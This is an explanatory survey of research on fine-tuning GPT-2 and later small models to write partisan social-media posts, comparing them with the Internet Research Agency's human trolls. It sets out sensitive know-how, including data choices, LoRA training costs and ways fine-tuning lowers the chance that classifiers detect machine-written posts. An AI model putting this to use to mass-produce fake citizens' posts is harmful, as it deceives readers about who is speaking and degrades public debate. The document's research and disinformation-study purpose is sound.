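# Synthetic political posts from small fine-tuned language models: GPT-2 and its successors

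## What synthetic political posts are and why GPT-2 raised the alarm

A synthetic political post is a message about politics written by a computer program, such as a tweet, a forum comment or a reply under a news story. Researchers worry about posts that read like the work of a committed supporter of one side. To produce them, someone gathers a few thousand real posts, for example by gun-rights campaigners, and uses them to train a program that can already write English. The program then generates new posts with the same opinions, grievances and turns of phrase. In 2019 and 2020 researchers showed that GPT-2, a free program small enough to run on one ordinary computer, could do this.

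GPT-2 is a language model that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "Taxes in this country are too", a model might assign 70 per cent to "high", 10 per cent to "low", 5 per cent to "complicated" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. It would usually pick "high", but sometimes it would pick another token and continue the sentence differently, so one opening can produce many different posts.

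Such a model gets its general command of English from pre-training, in which engineers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, until it predicts a very large body of text well. According to Microsoft's *gpt2*, a page describing the smallest version of the model, nobody labels the text by hand, which is why so much public writing can serve as training material. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller and more specific set of texts. OpenAI, the company that built GPT-2, first illustrated this with Amazon reviews. After fine-tuning on them, the model could write new reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. The same method produces partisan posts when a party replaces the star rating and an issue replaces the product category.

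GPT-2 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (another word for parameters) and run or alter the model without the developer's knowledge. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can log requests and close accounts, but it can't do either for copies that people download and run themselves. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, still offers the GPT-2 weights under a permissive licence.

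### The model and the announcement

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It trained the model on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, a dataset that Radford, Wu and colleagues named WebText in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. To let human readers filter out the junk, OpenAI's engineers followed links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and that had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's tally of votes.

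GPT-2 comes in four sizes: 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Older papers often list the two smallest as 117 million and 345 million because OpenAI first miscounted their parameters and later corrected the figures.

People were struck that the largest version could continue almost any opening in the same style for a page or more. But OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that a good sample usually took a few tries. The model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did much worse on technical or obscure ones. It repeated itself, changed topic without warning, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Most of these flaws are tolerable to someone who wants partisan posts, because the posts are short, they cover subjects people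 discuss constantly online, and a person can discard the bad ones.

OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It feared that the technology would make disinformation campaigns cheaper. It therefore withheld the full model and at first published only the smallest version, then released larger ones in stages, ending with the full model's 1.5-billion-parameter weights in November 2019.

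The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the public was amazed and concerned, while academic language researchers responded mostly negatively. Many of those researchers thought the model was nothing special and suspected that OpenAI was holding it back to get attention.

Nine months of monitoring did not settle the matter. In OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted potential abusers into three tiers: low-skilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They found discussion of misusing GPT-2 on public forums but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion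 had declined by May. This is decent evidence about the first two tiers, but it shows very little about state-sponsored groups, which do not plan on public forums and which Solaiman and colleagues considered the most likely to have both the means and the motive.

### False statements and false speakers

A political post can make false claims, misrepresent who is making them, or both. Distinguishing the two makes much of the field's vocabulary easier to understand.

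Misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning to mislead, while disinformation is false information that someone spreads with intent to deceive. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines disinformation slightly differently, as false information that people knowingly share to cause harm. It also includes a category called mal-information, which is genuine information that people share to cause harm, such as leaked private messages. A man who invents stories about a senator purely for advertising money is spreading disinformation under the first definition but may not be under the second, because he may not care whether he harms anyone. The test of intent to deceive is easier to apply to posts and more widely used.

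Propaganda is broader than either. It is material spread to advance an agenda, and it can be entirely true. Astroturfing means faking widespread grassroots support or opposition. It deceives people about who is speaking, and the statements themselves may be true, false or opinion.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) use the term "neural fake news" in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* for propaganda that a neural network (the type of program to which language models belong) writes in the style of real news. They had in mind whole articles with a headline, date and byline. A post has none of these, so applying the term to posts extends it to text that imitates an ordinary citizen rather than a newspaper. In First Draft's *One year on, we're still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder*, Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, who wrote the Council of Europe's report, urged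 people to drop the phrase "fake news", partly because politicians had begun using it for any coverage they disliked.

None of these terms depends on whether a machine did the writing. Some awkward cases show why that matters.

Fake citizens often post true statements. An account with an invented name might pose as a nurse in Ohio and post an accurate figure about hospital closures. The figure is not disinformation, because it is true, but the nurse is still a deception, and an operator who runs fifty such nurses is astroturfing. John Kelly, who runs the analysis firm Graphika, told US senators that in a propaganda outfit "most of what you publish is factual", so that people take the outlet seriously when it finally slips in something false. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* includes his testimony and the example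 of "Army of Jesus", a Russian-run Facebook page with over 216,000 followers. On most days the page posted devotional messages, which gave fact-checkers nothing to check, and then a week before the election it posted a hostile claim about Hillary Clinton and the Pledge of Allegiance.

A programmer might fine-tune a model on a politician's speeches and post the absurd results from an account labelled as a parody bot. The statements are false and a machine wrote them, but nobody is deceiving anybody as long as the label stays attached. Wardle and Derakhshan point out that the person who creates a message may differ from the person who distributes it. A stranger who crops the label out of a screenshot can turn the joke into disinformation.

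A real partisan may also post machine-written text under her own name, using a model to phrase an opinion she holds, much as a candidate uses a speechwriter. Some readers may feel cheated, but the post involves no false statement or invented person. If she posts the same opinion from twenty invented accounts, she is astroturfing, even if she typed every word herself. A tool that recognises machine-written text would therefore flag her honest post and miss a lie typed by hand.

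The last case is misinformation, a false post whose author believes it. When a language model writes the text, the intent that matters is that of whoever publishes it, and this can change as the post travels. A false claim that a paid troll posts as disinformation becomes misinformation when a retired teacher believes it and passes it on. The Russian campaign of 2016 spread mainly through this kind of sharing. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. Most of the Russian posts arrived as retweets, chiefly from ordinary accounts that the users followed, and by election day retweets made up 75 to 80 per cent of exposure.

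### The work that a model would replace

The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded and directed, ran that campaign. Its work is the standard example of an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shape the opinions or behaviour of a target population. It is also the obvious comparison for automated campaigns, because the agency paid people to write the kind of posts that many feared GPT-2 would generate.

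In 2015 the agency had about 400 employees, who worked twelve-hour shifts in some forty rooms. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, described a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments per shift. Each morning the staff received lists of themes and the conclusions their comments should reach. They learned to hide the politics among remarks about cakes and music. Managers penalised people who missed their quota or copied old posts. One employee reported pay of about $700 a month; staff on the English-language side could earn about $1,000. Assuming the lower wage and fifteen shifts a month, Savchuk's quota implies a wage cost of roughly 20 to 30 cents per item, which suggests that human-written propaganda was already cheap.

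The agency's American department had just over 80 employees by July 2016, a fraction of the total staff. Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, attribute the agency's American output to a team of 400, which is closer to the size of the entire agency. The $1.25 million a month often cited as the cost of the election campaign likewise covered a larger programme, "Project Lakhta", which included work inside Russia.

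In the summer of 2016 the American department published more than 1,000 pieces of content a week, or about a dozen per employee. That is slow if the job was mostly typing, though the count may leave out short replies. Much of the job was reading tens of thousands of American comments to learn how people argued, building up invented personalities over months, and organising rallies through Americans who did not know who they were dealing with.

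The Senate Intelligence Committee collected the totals by platform, and they look enormous. They also measure different things.

| Platform | Agency posts | Company's estimate of the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | about 61,500 | up to 126 million Americans came into contact with the content, 2015–2017 |
| Instagram | about 116,000 | 20 million users reached (outside researchers thought this too low) |
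| Twitter | 8.5 or 10.4 million (the committee gives both) | 1.4 million users liked, shared or otherwise engaged |

More than half of the tweets were in Russian, and 36 per cent were in English. "Contact" on Facebook means that a post may have appeared in someone's feed. On Twitter, where Eady and colleagues could see the feeds, 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average user in their sample had about 4 posts a day from those accounts in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

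A language model is useful to an operation like this because it can word every post differently. Williams and colleagues describe older forms of automation, which pasted one message into many accounts or swapped words in a template by rule. Both are easy to spot once a reader sees several of the messages side by side. To avoid that problem, the agency paid people to write posts and punished copying. A model trained on American text also writes American English, a skill the agency's recruits had to prove in a test. The model does not open the accounts, hide where they come from, or win followers for them.

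### The argument for concern

The case that small fine-tuned models threaten political debate rests on five premises.

1. Imitation: a small model, after fine-tuning, can write posts that match the opinions and style of a political group.
2. Humanness and credibility: readers take the posts for the work of a person, and find them believable, accurate and clear.
3. Persuasion: people who read the posts change their attitudes, compared with people who did not see them.
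4. Failure of detection: platforms and researchers cannot reliably pick out the posts, or the accounts that publish them.
5. Gain: real operations achieve more, or spend less, with a model than they did with human writers and older tricks.

Each premise is a separate empirical claim, and one could be true while another is false. Finding all of them plausible also supports the argument less than it seems to. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance. In practice the premises are not independent, and the argument can still hold if one is false. An operation that persuades nobody might still save money or bury a real discussion under noise, but that would be a different harm and would need its own evidence.

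Writers on this subject tend not to separate the premises. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain put a story written by GPT-2 beside a real one from the newspaper. They noted that good mimicry does not by itself have political consequences, a caveat many later writers left out, but they still warned of a growing challenge to democratic discourse. Their own research complicates the second premise. Readers noticed grammatical and factual errors in machine-written stories but still believed the stories, so readers won't necessarily disbelieve a text because it looks odd.

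Zellers and colleagues offer a clearer case of evidence that people overstate. They built Grover, a model that writes news articles and can also help detect them, and had it rewrite articles from propaganda sites. Paid raters scored the rewritten versions 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, against 2.19 for the human originals. Zellers and colleagues describe humans as "easily fooled" in the title of the section reporting this result. But the raters were judging whether the article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a question of style. The result is about credibility, and nobody measured whether the raters' opinions changed. The humanness experiments of Williams and colleagues have the same limit. For most models released since 2022, participants failed more than half the time to tell machine-written election content from human-written content, but the experiments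 did not test what participants came to believe about the election.

People have similarly treated the agency's audience figure of 126 million possible viewers as the number of people it influenced. When Eady and colleagues compared users' exposure to the Russian accounts with changes in their attitudes and votes, they found no meaningful relationship. Kreps and McCain had already argued that the agency wanted to entrench opinions, so failing to change minds would not count as a failure. That is a fair point, but Eady and colleagues tested part of it by looking at polarisation, and again found no meaningful relationship with exposure. Their study covers one platform and one campaign, and exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans, who had the least room to move towards Trump.

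## How fine-tuning teaches a small model to write like a partisan

Fine-tuning repeats the exercise of pre-training on different text. A training program feeds the model a real post and, at every position, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then records a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69, and 0.02 costs 3.91. The average penalty over all N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

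loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)]

Here p(1) is the model's probability for the first real token, p(2) is its probability for the second given the first, and so on.

After each batch of posts, the program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. This raises the probability of the real tokens and lowers the probability of the alternatives, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1. The adjustment is largest where the model was most wrong. If the real token had a probability of 0.02, the adjustment to its score is proportional to 0.98. If it had a probability of 0.90, the adjustment is proportional to only 0.10. Training on campaigners' posts therefore changes the model's grammar little, since the model already predicts grammar well, but has much more effect on its prediction of what follows "politicians are".

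Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to interpret than the loss itself. A perplexity of 15 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

Suppose the post is "Cut taxes now!" and the model reads it as four tokens.

| Token | Probability before | Penalty before | Probability after | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
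| taxes | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| now | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| ! | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average penalty (loss) | | 2.70 | | 1.32 |
| Perplexity | | about 15 | | about 3.8 |

Fine-tuning affects what the model writes more than the table suggests. The chance of the model producing exactly this post is the product of the four token probabilities. That product rose from 1 in 50,000 before fine-tuning to 1 in 200 afterwards. No single token became more than five times as likely, but the gains multiply, so the whole post became 250 times as likely. Similar posts also become more likely, because the model uses the same parameters for every sentence. The changes that made "Cut taxes now!" more likely do the same for "Cut spending now!", even if that post was not in the training set.

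The drop in perplexity is specific to the group whose posts the model was fine-tuned on. In *Attention is All They Need*, Rahman, Tully and Foster fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on three collections of Internet Research Agency posts, and each model best predicted unseen posts from its own collection.

### Why a few thousand posts are enough

GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of pre-training text contain roughly ten billion tokens. A fine-tuning set of three thousand posts, at 30 tokens each, contains 90,000, about a hundred-thousandth as many. That is too little to learn English from, but pre-training has already taught the model grammar and exposed it to text about taxes, guns and most well-known politicians. Fine-tuning only has to change how likely the model is to use each style it can already produce.

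Fine-tuning can change a model's style with very little data. In *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?*, Jones, Nurse and Li (2022) fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on the posts of each of 100 bloggers and 100 Twitter users, using 50 to 250 posts per person. They tested the imitations with authorship-attribution software, which predicts who wrote an anonymous text. They trained the software on real posts by five people, then ran it on the model's imitations of the same five. An imitation succeeded if the software attributed it to the person being imitated. Random guessing would be right one time in five.

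On blog posts, the best software scored above 0.8 out of 1 at matching fake posts to the bloggers they imitated, close to the 0.86 it scored on real posts. Fifty training posts worked about as well as 250. Jones and colleagues repeated the test with software that used only stylistic features, such as word length, capital letters and the number of words per sentence. The results hardly changed, so the model had learned more than each blogger's favourite subjects.

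Tweets were harder to imitate. When Jones and colleagues trained the classifiers on real tweets that GPT-2 had never seen, scores on the fake tweets fell to between 0.53 and 0.71, depending on the classifier. Some of the fakes' resemblance had been to the particular tweets in GPT-2's training set rather than to the person who wrote them. One kind of classifier also scored only about 0.4 on the fake blog posts throughout. The users were chosen at random and had no common cause to argue for.

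In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned newer models on up to 2,000 assorted tweets and compared features of the output with those of real tweets on eleven contested topics. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote tweets averaging about 210 characters, against 140 for people, and used emojis heavily. Afterwards its tweets averaged 150 characters and its use of emojis was close to the human rate. The fine-tuned models also swore about as often as people did, although their developers had trained them not to and the tweets used for fine-tuning were mild enough to pass OpenAI's content filter. GPT-4o used more hashtags than people before fine-tuning and fewer afterwards. The shortfall may be partly an artefact, since several of the collections of human tweets came from hashtag searches.

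Fine-tuning teaches a model tone as well as form. Rahman and colleagues described their model's posts as short and biting, full of certainty and outrage, with the hashtags at the end where real users put them.

### Stance as a shift in probabilities

A language model learns political opinions from which words tend to follow others. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues showed this in *CommunityLM* (2022) with the smallest GPT-2. They collected 4.7 million tweets from Twitter users who followed only Republican politicians and the same number from users who followed only Democratic ones, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. They then compared the two models' probabilities for the next word after "Dr. Fauci is a", a prompt about the public health official Anthony Fauci. The Democratic model gave "hero" a probability of 10.4 per cent, far ahead of any other word. The Republican model's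 most likely words were "liar" at 3.0 per cent and "joke" at 2.7 per cent.

But the Republican model still gave "hero" a probability of 2.1 per cent. About one in fifty of its sentences with that opening would praise Fauci, so anyone who wanted every post to agree would have to read the output and throw some away. A model that predicts a group well will reproduce its disagreements, and real Republicans didn't all agree about Fauci.

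To test whether the two models matched real opinion, Jiang and colleagues used a survey from April 2020 in which 3,080 American adults rated 30 politicians and social groups from 0 to 100. For each politician or group, they had both models write 1,000 short statements and used a separate program to score the statements as negative, neutral or positive. They predicted that the party whose model was more positive would also give the higher ratings in the survey. They tried several openings for the statements, and the table gives the best result for each method.

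| Method | Correct out of 30 (average where repeated) |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 21 |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning, told which party to speak for | 23.2 |
| GPT-2 design trained on the tweets alone, without pre-training | 27.2 |
| Searching the real tweets by surname or group name and scoring them | 28 |
| GPT-3 Curie, a larger successor, told which party to speak for | 28 |
| GPT-2 with fine-tuning | 29.2 |

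The fine-tuned model scored 97.3 per cent, about one item in 30 better than a keyword search, which scored 93.3 per cent and used a language model only for scoring. The model's score ranged from 25.4 to 29.2 out of 30 depending on the wording of the opening, and choosing the best wording on the same 30 items inflates the result. The test also measures only which party is warmer, not by how much.

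Still, fine-tuned GPT-2 beat plain GPT-2 by six items, a gap far too large to be explained by wording, and the model has just 124 million parameters. A version that skipped pre-training did worse, even with millions of tweets to learn from, which also supports the explanation of why fine-tuning needs little data. Jiang and colleagues think pre-training had supplied general knowledge about the people named.

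### Overfitting and copying

A model trained for too long starts memorizing a group's posts instead of learning its habits. Engineers check for this by measuring perplexity on posts held back from training. Suppose that over three passes through the training set, perplexity on the training posts falls from 15 to 8, then 4, then 2, while on the held-back posts it goes from 15 to 9, then 8, then 11. In the third pass the model is overfitting, because it still improves on posts it has seen but gets worse on new posts by the same people. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) dates the start of overfitting to the first pass in which perplexity on held-back text rises.

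A model fine-tuned on the same text enough times can memorize it. In *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents, which could not have been in the models' earlier training data. The models eventually reproduced the last 50 tokens of those documents word for word, but could almost never do this for similar documents left out of the fine-tuning.

For someone who wants fake citizens, copying defeats the purpose, because a search engine can find a recycled post.

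A hobbyist built *Trumpy*, a Twitter bot that imitated Donald Trump, by fine-tuning the second-smallest GPT-2 on 32,000 of Trump's tweets for over twelve hours. The larger versions worked less well because they tended to overfit and repeat old tweets verbatim.

Controlled experiments support that one person's impression. Tirumala and colleagues trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on the same text and found that the larger ones needed fewer passes to memorise 90 per cent of it, meaning that their top guess for the next token was right nine times out of ten. The larger models also memorised more before overfitting began. So a large model may already be copying while its perplexity on held-back posts is still improving, and the usual check would miss it. The models memorised nouns and numbers fastest. It is still unclear why size has this effect, though Tirumala and colleagues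 ruled out overfitting and learning speed as complete explanations.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, tested a setup closer to the hobbyist's. They fine-tuned all four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers published after the model's release, generated 1,000 samples from each, and checked the samples with plagiarism-detection software. When training could change every parameter, larger models copied more. Copying also increased when texts were repeated in the training set. When each text appeared twenty times, the software flagged more than half of the smallest model's samples as close paraphrases.

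Small models can also copy heavily, so size isn't the only cause. Jiang and colleagues trained each party's model on 4.7 million tweets, going through them ten times. Of the statements the models wrote with the best-performing opening, 65 per cent of the Republican ones and 70 per cent of the Democratic ones already existed in the training tweets. This makes the survey result less surprising, since the models were largely repeating real partisans' words. To reduce repetition, Jiang and colleagues recommend fewer passes through the data and a less rigid way of choosing tokens.

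### What the model does not learn

The training loss depends on how predictable the text is, not on whether it is true. If a group often repeats a rumour, a model trained on its posts will often repeat it too. The model will also make up new claims in the same style, because it can assign an invented statistic as high a probability as a real one.

The model has no information about events after its training text ends. Jiang and colleagues cut off their tweets on 10 April 2020, so their models could reflect partisan opinions of Joe Biden as a candidate but not as president. To cover later events, someone has to fine-tune the model again on newer text or add the information to the prompt.

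The model learns some features of posts only in outward form. Dawkins and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models wrote user mentions and web links that did not look realistic. A model can easily learn the format of a link, but a working link has to lead to a real page, and predicting tokens doesn't involve checking whether the page exists. The researchers expected that any competent operator would add real links in a separate step.

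A model fine-tuned on unconnected posts also lacks a plan. Unlike the agency's staff, it has no daily themes to follow and no character to maintain. It writes each post without access to earlier ones, even if the same invented nurse described her children the day before. *Trumpy* replied to strangers with non sequiturs, which its maker attributed to training on tweets that didn't follow from one another. It also got stuck in endless conversations with other bots.

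This weakness depends partly on how people arrange the training data. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave their model three of a user's earlier replies and the posts they answered, and trained it to write the fourth. This gives the model some earlier replies to be consistent with, but three are far too few to establish a character that lasts for months.

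### Adapters and the cost of training

Changing every parameter of a model takes a lot of memory, so most people who fine-tune larger models at home use adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that modifies the model's behaviour while the original parameters stay frozen. The most popular kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If part of the model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, LoRA learns two thin strips, one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000, and multiplies them to produce a correction to the grid. The strips hold 16,000 numbers, which is 1.6 per cent of the million in the grid. They can't express every correction, but a simple one seems to be enough to change a model's style or stance.

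The restriction also appears to curb copying. In Wang and Li's experiments, models fine-tuned with LoRA produced almost no plagiarism at any size or level of repetition, and lost little output quality. The hobbyist's trouble with the larger GPT-2 models might therefore not arise today, though the experiments used scientific papers, which are very different from tweets, and nobody has repeated the test on political posts.

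Dawkins and colleagues published what they spent on each model. They trained the two Llama models, whose weights Meta has released, with a form of LoRA on a rented graphics card. The GPT-4o models stay on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI charges for training them.

| Model | 800 training tweets | 2,000 training tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | $0.03 (10 minutes) | $0.07 (25 minutes) |
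| Llama, 8 billion parameters | $0.12 (42 minutes) | $0.30 (108 minutes) |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.74 (49 minutes) | $3.13 (38 minutes) |
| GPT-4o | $6.13 (184 minutes) | $26.11 (79 minutes) |

If a comment cost the Internet Research Agency 20 to 30 cents in wages, training three of the four Llama versions cost less than one comment, and training the fourth cost about the same. These prices exclude the work of collecting the tweets, running the model and sorting through the results. That work is now almost the whole cost, so cheaper training would change very little.

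### Fine-tuning or prompting

In 2019 fine-tuning was the only good way to get partisan posts out of a small model. GPT-2 could continue a text but was poor at following instructions, as its score of 23 out of 30 in the survey test suggests. Today anyone can prompt a chatbot by describing the post they want, without changing the model's parameters. This takes seconds and needs no training data.

Chatbots, however, are at a disadvantage in writing like partisans. After pre-training, a "base model" only continues text, and developers then post-train it into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves politely. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), commercial assistants often avoid giving personal opinions, especially on controversial topics. Fine-tuning on social media data brought most of the models in that study closer to human opinions, except where a model was already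 good at the task.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar effect outside politics. They used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how well models predicted what each person did, scored by negative log-probability, the same loss used in training. Assistants did worse than the base models they came from in almost every comparison. The gap was small, but in the Qwen family of open-weight models it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Telling the model the person's age, sex, nationality and education made practically no difference. Training on human behaviour did help. Centaur, a model that the same group had earlier fine-tuned on such experiments, also predicted people better in experiments it had not seen. These results concern button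 presses and survey answers, so they bear on political posts only indirectly, but they suggest that newer assistants won't automatically be better impersonators.

Two studies of social media replies directly compare prompting with fine-tuning, and their results seem to disagree at first. Münker and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from English and German political discussions on X, which took about 100 minutes on one graphics card. They measured how replies cluster by meaning, with 1 being a perfect match with real users. Scores rose from 0.90 with prompting alone to 0.96 with fine-tuning in English, and from 0.80 to 0.97 in German. The prompted replies were also too cheerful. The fine-tuned replies scored better on every measure, although software could still tell them from real ones better than chance.

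In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write replies to posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to tell these replies from real ones. Describing the user's personality in the prompt did not make the replies harder to detect. Showing the model ten of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant older posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Adding fine-tuning to these methods helped mainly the assistant models and made some base models easier to detect.

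The two results are compatible because the studies had different starting points. Münker and colleagues began with an assistant model and a fairly thin prompt, so there was a lot for fine-tuning to correct. Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, after good examples had already produced much of the improvement, and their base models had no assistant style to remove. Fine-tuning seems to add most to an assistant model, and little to a base model that can be shown plenty of real posts.

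Fine-tuning may also add more when the target is one distinctive voice. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models prompted with a few samples still struggled to imitate the style of everyday writers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 readers with advanced training in creative writing to compare imitations of famous authors by chatbots and by human experts. The readers strongly preferred the human versions when the chatbots had only a prompt with examples. After fine-tuning on an author's complete works, the chatbots' versions won about 74 per cent of the comparisons on faithfulness to the author's style. The median cost was $81 per author, and the imitations were no better for authors with more text to train on. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. The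 advantage is probably smaller for political posts, because a crowd of angry voters has a less distinctive style than a novelist.

In Pagan and colleagues' tests, the settings that best fooled the classifier also produced replies further in meaning from what the real user had written. Similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. A propagandist doesn't need to match what a particular user would have said, but does need the post to make the intended point. Dawkins and colleagues address this by pairing each training tweet with a short description of its topic and stance. Someone using the fine-tuned model can then specify a topic, even one from that morning's news, and a side to take, and the model writes in the style it learned from the tweets.

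## The demonstrations, from GPT-2 to today's small models

Security analysts, academics, students and hobbyists have tried to produce political text with small models. Most downloaded a free model and fine-tuned it on text from one group or one side. They differed much more in how they judged the results. Some used a program to check whether the output resembled the training text, some asked people, and a few put the output on public websites to see what would happen.

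### Copying the Internet Research Agency

FireEye, an American security company, fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on the Internet Research Agency's own English-language posts. Rahman and colleagues, who described the project in November 2019, completed it within a three-month summer internship. They drew the posts from four public collections: over 200,000 tweets published by NBC News, about 1.8 million published by the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight, almost 3 million published by Twitter, and posts from 944 suspected agency accounts on Reddit.

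To compare the collections, the team also fine-tuned a separate model on each of the three sets of tweets, after setting aside a third of each set for testing. They recorded every model's perplexity on every test set in a grid, with an added row for GPT-2 without fine-tuning. The lowest values were on the diagonal, which shows each model's perplexity on unseen tweets from its own set. Here is a smaller grid of the same kind, with invented numbers.

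| | Unseen posts from collection A | Unseen posts from collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on A | 12 | 20 |
| Model fine-tuned on B | 22 | 14 |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 60 | 65 |

In this example, each model predicts its own collection best, but both do far better than plain GPT-2 on the other collection too, so A and B must have a lot in common.

FireEye's diagonal shows that each model learned something particular to its own collection, though not necessarily something political. All three collections of tweets came from the same organisation, but they covered different accounts and years, and their compilers may have cleaned the text differently. A model that had learned only whether web links had been removed from its collection would also do best on that collection. Adding a column for tweets by ordinary American partisans would have shown whether the models had learned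 the agency's style or only the general style of tweets.

Influence operations struggle to capture the culture of the people they target, and Rahman and colleagues suggested that a fine-tuned model could let operations skip that work. But the model still depended on that work, because it learned from posts that the agency's staff wrote after months of reading American comments. An operation with no such archive could train on real partisans' posts instead, as Jiang and colleagues later did with Republican and Democratic tweets. That would probably work, but FireEye didn't try it. It published only a handful of samples as evidence of the quality of the model's posts.

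Two members of the team, Tully and Foster (2020), presented the fake posts at Black Hat, a security conference, in August 2020, alongside a cloned voice and fake portraits of the actor Tom Hanks. Their presentation was titled *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations*. Fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken a few hours on one graphics card, and they estimated the cost of adapting a model like this at tens of dollars. Their slides give the cost of training GPT-2 from scratch as $43,000, roughly a thousand times as much.

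Tully and Foster also argued that the posts don't have to be very good. People skim short, error-filled messages, so a fake only has to be "good enough" for some vocal users not to question it. This is plausible, but they reported no test with readers. It may also weaken the rest of the argument for concern, since people who skim past a machine's mistakes may not read closely enough to change their minds. Tully and Foster had caught several real operations using machine-made profile photos, but they gave no example of one using machine-written posts. In their slides, they told the audience to beware of "risk hyperbole".

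### Extremist ideologies and slanted news

Also in 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) fine-tuned GPT-2 on writings from four extremist ideologies: white supremacy, jihadism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They generated about 50 texts for each ideology and looked for its keywords in them. They also used topic clustering, in which a program groups texts that use similar words, to check whether the generated texts for each ideology landed in the same group as the real writings.

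Both methods are good at detecting a text's subject but bad at detecting which side it takes, because a text that condemns an ideology uses much of the same vocabulary as one that promotes it. Some of CTEC's output did argue for the opposing side, just as the Republican model sometimes called Anthony Fauci a hero. Fifty texts are too few to show how common this is. If three out of 50 switched sides, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 per cent. An operator could almost ignore the problem at 1 per cent, but would need someone to read every post at 17 per cent.

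Convincing readers who know a movement well is harder than matching its keywords, because extremist groups have their own slang and outsiders tend to get it wrong. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* reports a survey in which experts rated machine-written posts in the style of incel forums (incels are men who define themselves by their failure to find sexual partners, and often blame women for it) and paragraphs in the style of the magazines of the terrorist group ISIS. The experts gave the fakes high credibility scores, which is much better evidence of imitation than CTEC had. But regulars on a forum might notice things that people who only study the movement would miss.

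Ordinary party politics poses a different difficulty because a news story can be slanted without being openly partisan. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Viable Threat on News Reading*, imagined a dishonest news aggregator that collects other outlets' stories and rewrites each one to shift its readers' politics. They fine-tuned two copies of the smallest GPT-2, one on 85,664 left-leaning articles and one on 44,004 right-leaning ones. Each model then received text from a real story and produced a new version. They also fine-tuned Grover, a news-writing model built by Zellers and colleagues.

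A program trained on expert ratings, rather than a human reader, scored each training article from −42 for the far left to +42 for the far right. The same program scored the output, and it rated the rewritten stories as more extreme than the human ones. This test is partly circular because the program also labelled the training data. If it counts some irrelevant feature as a sign of the right, the articles it labels as right-leaning will be full of that feature, the model will learn to reproduce it, and the program will score the model's output as right-leaning.

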